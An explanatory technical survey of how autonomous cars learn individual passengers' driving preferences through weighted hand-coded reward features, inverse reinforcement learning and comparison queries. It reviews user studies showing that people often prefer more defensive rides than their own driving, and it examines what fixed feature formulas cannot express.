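# Hand-designed reward features and individual driving styles: what they capture and what missing features do

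## How a driver's preferences become a reward function

People can drive the same road safely in many ways, and they differ in which they prefer. To fit an automated car to one person, engineers often use a reward function, a rule that scores every possible drive and gives higher scores to the ones that person prefers. The car then follows the highest-scoring drive its planner can find. In the usual design, the score depends on a short list of measured features that engineers choose in advance, such as speed and the distance to other cars. The system uses the person's own driving, or their answers to questions, to learn only how much each feature counts.

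Basu (2019), in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, gives the example of a car about to change lanes while another car approaches from behind in the target lane. A passenger who values safety far more than speed would want the car to slow down and merge behind the other one, while a passenger who prizes speed would want it to merge in front. Both care about safety and speed but weigh them differently, and a fixed list of features with adjustable weights represents that kind of difference well. Other differences between drivers may not be of this kind.

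### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is the path, heading and speed of a car over a few seconds, stored as a sequence of snapshots. People compare trajectories, and the model scores them. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) uses a driving simulator in which each snapshot holds eight numbers: the automated car's position across the road, position along the road, heading and speed, and the same four for a second car nearby.

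A feature is a number that measures one aspect of a trajectory. Katz and colleagues used four, for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading along the road and avoiding collisions. These features are hand-coded, meaning that an engineer wrote each formula and it stays the same while the model learns. Each formula gives a value for every snapshot, and those values add up to the feature's total. Other features only make sense for a whole trajectory. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) mentions average speed and the smallest distance to the closest car.

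A weight is the learned number that expresses how much one feature counts for one person. If Φ stands for the list of feature values of a trajectory and w for the list of weights, the reward is

R = w·Φ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + wₖΦₖ

The reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The lane change example can be scored on two features, progress and clearance, using invented values. Merging in front scores 0.9 on progress and 0.3 on clearance, while merging behind scores 0.4 and 0.8. For a passenger with weights of 3 on progress and 1 on clearance, merging in front earns a reward of 3.0 and merging behind earns 2.0. Swapping the weights changes the rewards to 1.8 and 2.8, so merging behind now ranks higher even though the feature values are the same.

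Adding up the features assumes that people trade them off at a fixed rate. An extra 0.1 of clearance makes up for the same loss of progress whether the car has plenty of room or hardly any, unless the engineer has built the difference into the clearance formula. Researchers accept this restriction because it leaves little to learn. According to *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a person's preferences can be estimated from limited input if the hand-crafted features are well chosen. A flexible model that starts from the raw state needs far more input, because many different functions could explain the same answers. Bıyık adds a computational reason: the learning method described below, which keeps track of every plausible set of weights, becomes infeasible as the number of weights grows.

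### Demonstrations and comparisons

One of the two main sources of evidence about the weights is the person's own driving. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from that driving, assuming that the driver is at least roughly pursuing a high reward. A widely used version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, treats the probability of a trajectory as proportional to the exponential of its reward and searches for the weights that make the recorded drives most probable.

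*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fits a reward function to human driving of small vehicles travelling in pairs. For each recorded instant, a planner generated a set of possible motions for the next three seconds. The researchers treated the motion closest to what the driver did as the driver's choice, and fitted one constant set of feature weights to 900 such samples. The fitted weights reached a log-likelihood of −3.346, against −3.786 for equal weights and −4.774 for chance. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 3.5%, 2.3% and 0.8% for the chosen motion. On the log scale, equal weights gave roughly two thirds of the improvement over chance, so that share came from the choice of features rather than from fitting their weights.

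Demonstrations do not determine a single reward function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because several reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour. Basu points out that, in the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any driving because it makes every drive equally good. The maximum-entropy version narrows the choice by scoring each reward function on how probable it makes the recorded drives. A reward of zero scores poorly because it makes no drive more probable than any other.

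The other source is a comparison query, in which a person sees two trajectories and picks the one they prefer. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues proposed learning driving rewards this way in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). They reasoned that people may find it hard to demonstrate what they want, such as an aggressive manoeuvre, or to put a number on how good a drive is, but easier to pick the better of two. However, each answer gives at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration records what the driver did at every moment. Bıyık therefore recommends, where possible, using demonstrations for a rough first estimate and comparisons to refine it.

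A system can also infer preferences without asking the passenger to compare drives. The system in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares whole episodes of driving by the passenger's average emotion score and assumes that the passenger prefers the higher-scoring episode. The passengers were simulated, so the link between measured emotion and preference remains an assumption.

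### From a reward to a choice

People make mistakes, and sometimes they barely care which option they get. A choice model allows for this by turning a difference in reward into the probability that a person picks one trajectory. The standard formula is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

When the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. So the passenger in the example, whose reward is 3.0 for merging in front and 2.0 for merging behind, would choose to merge in front about 73 times out of 100. A difference of 2 raises the probability to 88%, and a difference of 3 raises it to 95%. In this model, people often choose the lower-reward drive when the two rewards are close and seldom do when they are far apart.

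Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, note that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves a person's ranking of trajectories unchanged. If people never made mistakes, only the proportions between the weights would matter. With the sigmoid, larger weights also mean more consistent answers. Doubling both weights in the example raises the share of the time the passenger chooses to merge in front from 73% to 88%. Some researchers represent this consistency with a separate number, the rationality coefficient, and limit the overall size of the weights.

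### The learning loop

Learning from comparisons starts with a probability distribution over possible weights. Katz and colleagues began by treating all values in a chosen range as equally likely. After the person answers a query, Bayes' rule updates the distribution. The new probability of each set of weights is proportional to its old probability times the probability that someone with those weights would have given that answer.

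Suppose for simplicity that a passenger either favours progress, with weights of 3 on progress and 1 on clearance, or favours clearance, with the weights reversed, and that both are equally likely initially. The passenger chooses to merge in front. Someone who favours progress would do so 73% of the time and someone who favours clearance 27% of the time, so the probability that this passenger favours progress rises from 50% to 73%. If the passenger makes the same choice in a second query with the same differences in reward, the probability rises to 88%. If the passenger instead chooses to merge behind the second time, it falls back to 50%. A single mistaken answer therefore slows the learning, but later answers can correct it. The calculation assumes that each answer depends only on the current query and the weights, and not on earlier answers.

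In real models, the weights can take any value in a continuous range, and no simple formula describes how probability is distributed over them after a few answers. Researchers therefore represent the distribution with a large sample of weight vectors, in which more probable vectors appear more often. Bıyık and Sadigh used 1,000 vectors.

The system then chooses a new query. Random pairs waste the person's time, because the model can already predict many of the answers. Active querying means choosing each comparison so that its answer gives the model as much information as possible. Sadigh and colleagues picked the query that would rule out the largest share of the remaining possibilities. Bıyık shows that, for a choice between two trajectories, the ideal query by this measure is one where the current model gives each answer a 50% chance. Two nearly identical trajectories also meet that standard,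 but a person can hardly tell them apart.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, replaced this measure with information gain, which favours queries that the model cannot predict but the person can answer with confidence. The lane change is such a query, because the two kinds of passenger would clearly prefer different options. But information gain does not guarantee sensible questions. Katz and colleagues show a query chosen this way in which the car either crashes repeatedly into the other vehicle or leaves the road and drives backwards. They instead took two probable sets of weights that were far apart, computed the best trajectory for each, and showed the person both.

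The cycle of query, answer and update repeats until the estimate settles. In a simple simulated driving task, Bıyık found that 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible driving. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) still use the basic design in *Asking Smarter Questions*, where they teach a robot arm with the same weighted sum, a close variant of the same choice model, and queries that maximise information gain. They add to it by aiming the queries at the features that a person's earlier demonstrations covered badly.

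### What the loop leaves fixed

Each step of this loop changes the weights but not the features. Merker and colleagues allow the features to come from an engineer, an earlier round of learning or a language model, but they too assume that the candidate features are listed before the queries begin.

Under this formula, two trajectories with the same feature values have the same reward, whatever the weights. For example, a car could drive down the middle of an empty lane while slowing steadily, or it could pass through the same speeds in a jumbled order, surging and braking. The four features of Katz and colleagues have the same totals for both drives, because a sum doesn't depend on order. The model therefore predicts a 50% chance of either choice, even for a passenger who would hate the second drive, and further answers cannot change that prediction.

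Whether such gaps matter depends on what the model is for. Katz and colleagues considered their four features good enough to produce reasonable driving, given suitable weights. But they hypothesised that the same features could not fully describe what a driver wants or distinguish driving styles, which are the stable differences between people in how they drive or want to be driven. Nearly everyone wants a car to stay on the road and avoid collisions, so a model can get those things right and still miss what is particular to one person.

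When a model fails to match a person, the list of features is only one possible cause. A missing feature is an aspect of driving, like the surging and braking above, that affects the person's choices but that no available feature measures. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), a robot in a simulated feeding task learned a successful reward only when the model could observe everything the preferences depended on.

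A feature can also measure the right quantity but have the wrong functional form. If the feature is speed itself, no weight on it can express a preference for 100 km/h over both 80 and 120.

Sometimes the features are adequate, but their weights change with the situation. Basu describes a passenger who is happy to let another car merge, grows frustrated with its behavior, and then wants to overtake it. A model with one fixed set of weights can only represent this change of mind as an error.

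Some answers are also noisy in ways that do not follow the sigmoid. People misjudge what they see or overlook one thing while attending to another, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) predicts that they will depart from any simple choice model.

Finally, the model may target the wrong behaviour. Basu found that people in a driving simulator tended to prefer a more defensive ride than their own driving, so a model can predict someone's driving very accurately and still produce a ride they do not want.

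## Choosing what to match: how people drive or how they want to be driven

Before judging a list of features, an engineer has to decide which behaviour the model should match. Suppose a driver follows other cars at a gap of 1.2 seconds but would like a gap of 2 seconds as a passenger. The engineer includes the gap as a feature and fits the weights to the person's own driving, so the model favours the short gap. When the same person later chooses between two rides, they pick the one with the longer gap, which the model fails to predict. Someone who sees only the failed prediction may look for a missing feature, although the relevant one is already on the list. Adding features would not help, because the weights were fitted to how the person drives rather than how they want to be driven.

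Designers often assume that people want to be driven the way they drive. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still states that people would expect an automated car to drive much as they do. Its system expresses a user's style as a single number, which the user enters to control how the car drives.

### Passengers of their own driving

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested the assumption with 15 university students, most of them aged 18 to 24. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile simulated track with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. The track had 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway or turning at traffic lights.

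The students later returned as passengers for six of those tasks, which the researchers had combined into four. In the first, a slowing car ahead forced a lane change. The second added a car approaching fast in the target lane. The third was a stop at a red light followed by a left turn, and the fourth was a right turn on green. The students experienced each task in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own.

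The students did not know that one of the styles was their own. In pilot runs, people had recognised their own driving from the simulator's tight brakes and oversensitive steering, so Basu and colleagues adjusted the controls, changed the scenery and the other cars, and reordered the tasks. They also smoothed out some of the side-to-side wobble on the expressway without changing the distances between cars. The students rated each style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

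To compare the styles, the researchers computed a defensiveness score from features taken mostly from earlier studies. These included the distance and time gap to the car ahead, how far before a junction the driver braked, and the speed in turns. They put every feature on a common scale, with higher values meaning more defensive driving, and averaged them for each task. The score is therefore itself a sum of hand-coded features, with the same weights for everyone.

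Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. That count alone is weak evidence, since careless ratings of four styles on four tasks would also produce some mismatches. The preferred styles were more defensive than the students' own driving (p = .0121), which is more informative. But this evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests, because the test treated several observations from each student as independent.

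The difference also varied by task (p = .0101), so the weights may need to change with the traffic. It was statistically significant only on the second and third tasks. On the first, the students on average chose a more aggressive style than their own. Several had driven that task more defensively than the defensive car but still preferred that car to their own style.

Many students misjudged how they drove. Depending on the task, 46% to 67% failed to pick out their own style, and the defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs correlated only .40 with that of their actual driving. One student said the car left more room than they would have, although it was driving in that student's own style. However, the style students thought was theirs correlated .86 with the style they preferred, and on each task at least 80% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own.

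Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But the same person gave both ratings for each ride, so the correlation could also arise because people who enjoy a ride are inclined to say that it resembles their own driving.

A few students judged the rides by aspects of driving that the study had not measured. The researchers list their limited features as a weakness, because they had described driving style only by how defensive it was. Two rides with the same defensiveness score could therefore have felt quite different. The students also had only four styles to choose from, so the results show which of these they liked best, not what they would ideally have wanted.

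### Evidence from other simulators and a real motorway

Larger and more realistic experiments have mostly had similar results. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that 32 people completed in a simulator on a moving platform. The participants steered along a rural road while the car controlled its speed, and the researchers secretly recorded their paths. The participants then rode in a replay of their own driving and in three prepared styles: passive, sporty and lane-centred. On average, they rated their satisfaction with their own driving at 6.96 out of 10 and with the passive style at 8.34. Only 18% clearly recognised the replay. Half the people in the study had never used a driving simulator, so some of the low ratings may reflect clumsy steering rather than style.

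In the same experiment, people seemed to react to an aspect of driving without noticing it. The passive car moved about 20 cm away from oncoming trucks, while cars driving in the two other prepared styles hardly moved aside. Participants felt almost equally relaxed in the passive car whether or not a truck was coming, but less relaxed in the others when one approached. Only 15% had clearly noticed that the cars reacted differently to oncoming traffic. An engineer who built a feature list by asking these passengers what mattered to them could easily have left out how the car responds to oncoming traffic.

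People also choose calmer driving when they can adjust the car themselves. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people changed an automated car's settings during a simulated motorway drive. The resulting rides were slower and smoother than the participants' own driving, with longer gaps and a more central position in the lane. Part of the difference may come from the car's controller, since the settings the researchers describe do not include lane position. A separate study, *From Manual to Automated Driving* (Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues, 2025), also found a preference for longer gaps. Its 28 participants generally wanted cruise control to keep a larger gap than they kept themselves, although this depended on their driving style.

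The main evidence against a difference between how people drive and how they want to be driven comes from a study on a German motorway. In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics on Driving Style* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023), 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drove as usual on the way out, then demonstrated on the way back how they would want an automated car to drive. The two styles hardly differed, averaging 0.38 for normal driving and 0.36 for the demonstration on a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive).

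The participants then rode the same route in a defensive automated car with a safety driver. Those whose own style was close to the car's gave it an average comfort rating of 2.26, on a scale from −3 to 3, while those who normally drove more aggressively gave it 1.83. This suggests a car can be too defensive for some people. Nobody rode in a car more aggressive than their own driving, so the experiment did not test whether they would have disliked that more.

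The nearly identical halves could mean that people want what they already do, or that they cannot demonstrate a style they don't normally drive, a difficulty Basu and colleagues had raised. The score may also have missed the difference. Vasile and colleagues built it from four numbers: top speed, the typical gap, the share of time spent at gaps below one second and the share spent above the speed limit. None of these measures lane choice or the path through a curve, yet people who wanted the automated car's style rated it higher on both than people who did not.

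### Self-reports and trust

Questionnaires can reach more people, but they measure how people believe they drive. Craig and Nojoumian, in *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, asked 352 people about their own habits and what they would expect of a self-driving car. They scored cautious answers 0, moderate ones 0.5 and aggressive ones 1. The average was 0.482 for the respondents' own driving and 0.381 for the car, so people wanted a car less aggressive than they described themselves. In the experiment by Basu and colleagues, by contrast, the style people preferred was nearly the same as the one they thought was theirs. The results may differ because rating a ride and answering questions about an imagined car draw on different judgments.

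Craig and Nojoumian found no significant difference between the two scores among respondents who trusted AI or self-driving cars. They infer that these people want a car that drives as they do, but a non-significant result does not establish that.

Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, offer more detail on trust. They gave 103 people written scenarios and asked how fast they would drive and how fast they would want the car to go. Their fitted relationship, with trust rated from 1 to 5, was

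preferred car speed − own speed = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust (in km/h)

At the lowest level of trust, people wanted the car to go about 8 km/h slower than they would drive themselves. At the highest level, the difference was 0.2 km/h. Trust accounted for about 15% of the variation, so other factors explained most of it. The result compares different people at one time, but it raises the possibility that passengers will prefer a style closer to their own as they come to trust the car.

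### Learning from corrections

A car can also start with a standard style and learn from the moments when the driver overrides it. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues tested this in a simulator with 43 regular users of driver assistance (*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, 2026). They used a copy of a production system that controls only the car's speed. It keeps to the speed limit and slows for curves, and the driver can press a pedal or change the set speed at any time.

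Schwager and colleagues chose not to copy manual driving because findings are mixed on whether people want that. They also note that earlier projects usually checked how closely a model reproduced someone's driving, without asking the person whether they liked it. They also didn't copy drivers' pedal corrections exactly, because people tend to react late and then overcorrect. Their algorithm starts each correction up to three seconds earlier than the driver did and moves the planned speed only halfway towards the driver's. If the car planned 80 km/h and the driver pushed it to 90, the car would plan about 85 on the next drive. Another push to 90 would raise that to 87.5. But the algorithm adopts changes to the set speed in full.

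Each participant drove a 4.5 km rural road three times with the standard system and three times with the learning one. They did not intervene on the last drive with each system. Their satisfaction with the car's speed rose from 3.06 to 4.14 out of 5, and 40 of the 43 rated the learning system higher on this measure. The share of driving time with a correction in effect fell from 55% to 23%.

Everyone used the standard system first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. More importantly, the standard system learned nothing, and nobody rode in a car that copied their manual driving. The experiment therefore shows that learning from corrections can help, but not that it works better than imitation.

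Overall satisfaction rose less, from 3.69 to 4.27, and six people rated the learning system lower than the standard one. Several participants preferred the learning system's speed but disliked that it departed from the displayed speed without explanation. A person can therefore give a low overall rating for reasons that no trajectory feature would capture.

The system stores what it learns by location and has no reward function. Schwager and colleagues chose this design because drivers in their earlier recordings had consistently overridden the car in a few particular curves but not in all similar ones. This pattern would be hard to explain with a model that described curves only by their sharpness and the car's speed.

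### Which evidence to use

Demonstrations are the natural choice for predicting how someone will drive, and they quickly provide a lot of information. But they are a biased starting point for a car that should suit its passenger. Most of the experiments suggest that the bias is towards aggressive driving, and its size varies with the person, the task and probably trust, so engineers cannot remove it by making every car more cautious by the same amount. Asking people to demonstrate the ride they want may not solve the problem either, since the drivers on the German motorway changed their driving so little.

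With comparisons, researchers can ask people directly how they want to be driven, and can include driving that those people would never do themselves. This makes comparisons better evidence for a passenger's preferences, provided that people judge the options as they would from inside the car. Someone watching two short animations may care less about hard braking than someone who feels it. Each answer also gives little information, so Basu proposes following each comparison with a question about which feature mattered most. The oncoming trucks suggest that this question won't reveal every influence, since people cannot name one they have not noticed.

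Corrections come from people using the system. Sajednia, Akash and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, found that pressing the brake was among the main factors correlated with the style people preferred. But a correction is a reaction to what the car was doing at that moment, and it may be late, exaggerated or accidental. Some participants in Schwager and colleagues' experiment found it irritating to undo a mistake the car had learned. A lack of correction is also ambiguous, because the driver may be content, tolerant or not paying attention.

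When a model fitted to how someone drives fails to predict their choices as a passenger, an engineer can refit the same features to some of those choices and test the result on the rest. If the errors mostly disappear, the features were adequate, and the problem was fitting the model to how the person drives instead of how they want to be driven. If the errors remain, a missing feature becomes a more likely explanation.

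## Writing the features by hand and fitting weights to each driver

If a model fitted to the right behaviour still mispredicts a person, the cause may be the feature formulas. Each formula fixes in advance which speed, position or distance counts as good, and the weight only sets how much that feature matters.

### The formulas of a widely used simulator

Many experiments on driving preferences use the same simulator as Katz and colleagues. It simulates two cars on a straight three-lane road. One car always takes the same path from the right lane into the middle one, and a participant judges how the other car should drive around it. The table gives the formulas for the four features introduced earlier, with one correction to the lane formula.

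| Feature | Formula | Where it is highest | What no weight can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane | exp(−30 × min((x − 0.17)², x², (x + 0.17)²)) | At the centre of any lane | A favourite lane, or a position off-centre |
| Keeping speed | −(v − 1)² | At v = 1 | A preferred speed other than 1 |
| Heading | sin θ | At θ = 90° | A difference between veering left and veering right |
| Avoiding collisions | −exp(−(7(x − x′)² + 3(y − y′)²)) | As far away as possible | Whether the other car is ahead or behind |

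Here x and y are the automated car's position across and along the road, v is its speed, θ is its heading, and x′ and y′ are the other car's position. The lane centres lie at x = −0.17, 0 and 0.17. The maximum speed is v = 1, and a heading of 90° points straight down the road. Katz and colleagues designed the features so that higher values are better, and allow only weights of zero or more.

The lane formula in their paper has nothing in front of the minimum, which appears to be a misprint. As printed, the formula gives 1 at a lane centre, 1.007 on the line between two lanes, and 1.029 a full lane width outside the centre of an outer lane, where the car has left the road. If the feature's weight were positive, the car would earn more reward by leaving its lane.

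*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) gives the same simulator's lane feature with a factor of −30, which produces 1, 0.81 and 0.42 at those three places. Adding only a minus sign would put the values in the right order, but they would be 1, 0.99 and 0.97, so the feature would hardly vary. Katz and colleagues got reasonable driving from their features, so the mistake is probably only in the printed table.

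*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also omits the minus sign, but this matters less there because the weights can be negative. If an engineer copied the printed formula and kept the weights at zero or above, the best available weight for a passenger who likes to stay in lane would be zero, as if lane keeping did not matter to them.

### What no weight can express

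Multiplying a feature by a positive weight scales its values but doesn't move its peak. The speed feature peaks at v = 1, which Bıyık describes as the maximum allowed speed. Its weight can represent how much a person minds deviating from that speed, but not a preference for a different speed.

Suppose a passenger likes to travel at 80% of the maximum speed and always picks a drive at 0.8 over one at 1.0 or 0.6. The feature averages −0.04 over the drive at 0.8, 0 at 1.0 and −0.16 at 0.6. Choosing 0.8 over 1.0 pulls the weight down, while choosing 0.8 over 0.6 pushes it up. If the data contain equal numbers of both choices, the best-fitting weight under the sigmoid choice model is about 11. The fitted model then gives an 80% chance that the passenger picks 0.8 over 0.6, but only a 39% chance that they pick 0.8 over 1.0. It therefore represents the passenger as preferring the maximum speed and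 often choosing by mistake, even though their choices were perfectly consistent.

The lane feature has three peaks of equal height, so no weight on it can represent a preference for the right-hand lane. It also penalises every move away from a lane centre. Some passengers, like those in Haselberger and colleagues' experiment, want the car to move away from oncoming trucks. A high weight on the feature would penalise that move, and a low weight would make these passengers appear not to care about lanes.

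The collision feature uses squared distances, so it ignores direction. When the other car is one lane over and 0.5 ahead or behind, the value is −exp(−(7 × 0.17² + 3 × 0.5²)), or about −0.386. A passenger may be relaxed about a car they can see in front and uneasy about one close behind, but a larger weight increases the penalty for both equally. The formula also leaves out speed, so a gap that is closing fast counts the same as a growing gap of the same size.

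Over a whole trajectory, other features can partly make up for this. Merging in front of a car often takes more speed than merging behind it, so the two manoeuvres have different speed totals. If a person prefers to merge in front, the weight fitted to speed may therefore predict their choices. But the prediction can fail in slow traffic, where merging in front may take no extra speed.

### Formulas that leave room for the driver

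These limits come from the particular formulas, and a weighted sum with different features can avoid some of the limits. Replacing −(v − 1)² with two features, v and −v², lets the weights determine the ideal speed. With weights of 1.6 and 1, the reward is 1.6v − v², which peaks at v = 0.8. In general, the ideal speed is the first weight divided by twice the second. The engineer still writes both formulas, but the model has one more weight to learn.

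In *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022) divided speeds from 18 to 43 m/s into five bands and distances to the car ahead, up to 120 m, into another five. Each of the 25 combinations is a feature that equals 1 when the car is in that combination and 0 otherwise. The weights show which speeds and distances a driver prefers. For one driver, the highest weight was on 28 to 33 m/s (roughly 100 to 120 km/h) at a distance of 24 to 48 m.

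Sheng and colleagues fitted weights to 42 drivers using data from everyday driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They sorted the drivers into four groups that differed in both speed and following distance. One group drove fast and close to the car ahead, while another drove slowly and close. The researchers note that the slow and close pattern is common in heavy traffic, so it may partly reflect when those people drove rather than how they like to drive.

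They also tested whether a small sample of someone's driving reveals the same style as the rest of it. They assigned each of seven other drivers to a group using up to ten episodes of following a car, then checked the assignment against weights fitted to that driver's remaining episodes. The best accuracy was 85.7%, or six of the seven drivers. This is encouraging evidence that the weights reflect something stable about a person, but it comes from very few people.

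The map is also coarse. At 30 m/s, the 24 to 48 m band covers drivers from 0.8 to 1.6 seconds behind the car ahead, so those at the two ends look the same. Narrower bands would separate them, but the model would need enough driving data in each band to learn its weight. The map also doesn't represent lane changes or how smoothly someone brakes.

### Jerk, headway and courtesy

The simulator's list has no features for some aspects of driving, such as jerk, time headway and courtesy. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel when braking starts or stops suddenly. Time headway is the number of seconds it takes to cover the gap to the car ahead, found by dividing the gap by one's own speed. Courtesy is the care a driver takes not to inconvenience others.

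Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include a feature for each. They use eight features in total:

- speed
- forward or backward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk, each counted by size regardless of direction
- risk from the car in front and risk from the car behind
- collision
- the braking that the car forces on others.

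They define the risk from the car in front as exp(−headway). A 30 m gap is a headway of one second at 30 m/s, which gives a risk of 0.37, and two seconds at 15 m/s, which gives 0.14. The simulator's collision feature would score both the same. Since the cars in front and behind have separate features, the weights can also show which of the two bothers a driver more. But the formula always counts a longer headway as safer, so a preferred headway can only emerge as a compromise with speed and the other features.

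A longer list of features is still incomplete. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) name many things that contribute to the value of a drive, including time, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience and effects on people nearby. They recommend checking every reward function for missing attributes.

They also warn against rewarding a habit instead of a result. They judged that 13 of 19 publications on training automated cars by trial and error did this, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the lane centre or away from other vehicles. Such habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes, for instance, also discourages a car from moving away from someone who is driving unpredictably. The lane feature in the simulator carries the same risk. A passenger who values lane keeping only as a means to safety will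 sometimes prefer the drive that scores worse.

### Fitting weights to individual drivers

The case for fixed features is that engineers can correct bad formulas and add missing ones, after which a few weights per person may be enough. Huang and colleagues chose a weighted sum because each weight has a readable physical meaning. They considered a neural network more expressive but feared it would be harder to interpret and would work less well in new situations. The evidence from real roads comes from demonstrations, so it shows how people drive and is only indirect evidence of how they want to be driven.

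An early example is *Learning driving styles for autonomous vehicles from demonstration* by Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015), which learned weights from motorway driving. According to Sheng and colleagues, the method produced different average acceleration and jerk for two drivers, and Kuderer and colleagues concluded that it could learn a distinct driving style for each. This shows that weights can capture differences between two people in quantities the engineer measured. It cannot show whether the drivers also differed in ways the features missed, and two drivers are too few to tell how often weights would be enough.

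Huang and colleagues tested more drivers, using recordings of 100 vehicles on a 640-metre stretch of a US highway. For each moment, they generated about 30 possible motions for the next five seconds, covering different speeds and lanes. To compare personal weights with shared ones, they then fitted a separate set of weights to each driver and one shared set to 150 samples from 20 vehicles.

The error was the distance from the driver's true position to the nearest endpoint of the model's three most probable motions. It averaged 2.07 m with personal weights, 23% less than the 2.68 m with shared weights. Assuming that the car kept its speed gave an error of 4.99 m, although that method made only one prediction instead of three.

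The fitted weights also gave readable explanations. For a driver who put speed above comfort, the model assigned nearly 75% probability to overtaking on the right, which the driver did. For another, who put comfort first, it assigned 88% to staying in lane. Most drivers had high weights on avoiding risk in front and behind, and differed more in their weights on speed, comfort and courtesy.

However, the test probably overstates how much of this is personal style. Each vehicle was in view for only 50 to 70 seconds, which Huang and colleagues cut into 50 five-second samples, so neighbouring samples start about a second apart and mostly overlap. They picked 35 at random for fitting and tested on the other 15, so much of each test sample was also in the fitting data. The personal weights may therefore reflect the traffic in that minute as well as the driver. Fitting the weights on one day and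 testing them on another would be a stronger test, but each driver appeared only once.

In the main test, the model was given the surrounding cars' future movements, apart from their reactions to the driver. When it had to forecast those movements, the advantage of personal weights shrank from 0.62 m to 0.41 m. The researchers also replaced each recorded path with a smooth curve, because real driving was too uneven to match the motions they generated. Although jerk was one of the features, this smoothing removed much of what might distinguish a smooth driver from a rough one.

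A small error in metres can also hide a serious mistake. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) point out in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* that a predicted path may end close to the real one and still run into a car in the next lane. They propose checking first whether the model predicts the right manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and only then how closely it matches the details.

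They fitted a model with four features (preferred speed, lane keeping, staying on the road and avoiding collisions) to real highway driving and applied this check to it. Although the weights varied between drivers, the model predicted the right kind of manoeuvre only 40% of the time. This is direct evidence against relying on a short list like the simulator's. But the model also assumed that drivers always choose the motion with the highest reward, which could also explain the errors.

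Weights can capture differences in driving style even when the drivers are not identified. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, used 270 recorded drives through two roundabouts, most of them with little interference from other cars. One of their methods groups drives with similar feature values and learns separate weights for each group, while the feature formulas stay the same. They report that several sets of weights described the drives better than one, and that the resulting styles matched how people in a user study interpreted them. But these styles describe individual drives, and without several drives from the same person, the data cannot show whether someone who drove calmly that day usually does.

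### Adding courtesy to the list

Engineers can also improve a fixed list by writing a better feature. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, did this with courtesy. They worked with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Their feature compares the cost to another driver with the cost that driver would have had in an alternative situation:

courtesy cost = max(0, cost to the other driver − their cost in the alternative)

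The maximum penalises a car for making things worse for the other driver than the alternative would, but gives it no reward for making them better. Using the other driver's full cost instead would penalise the car for problems it did not cause.

Two engineers could both add courtesy to their lists of features and get opposite behaviour, depending on which alternative they choose. The alternative can be that the car is not on the road, that it does whatever would help the other driver most, or that it carries on as before. Sun and colleagues simulated a car driving straight on while a human driver wanted to turn right into its path. The courteous car slowed down and let the human go first with either of the first two alternatives, but went first with the third, because the human would have had to wait anyway.

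To see whether courtesy helps explain real driving, the researchers selected 153 lane changes to the left on a Californian highway. They fitted two models to 100 of these and tested both on the other 53. The first model had features for speed, jerk, steering, distance to the target lane and closeness to other cars, and the second also included courtesy. An additional feature almost always improves the fit to the data a model was fitted on, so the models should be compared on the test set. On that set, the model with courtesy produced paths closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind.

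Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit from their own version of courtesy, the braking that a car forces on others. Removing it raised the test error from 2.68 m to 3.41 m with shared weights, but only from 2.07 m to 2.20 m with personal ones. The personal weights on the other features may have adjusted to make up for the missing one.

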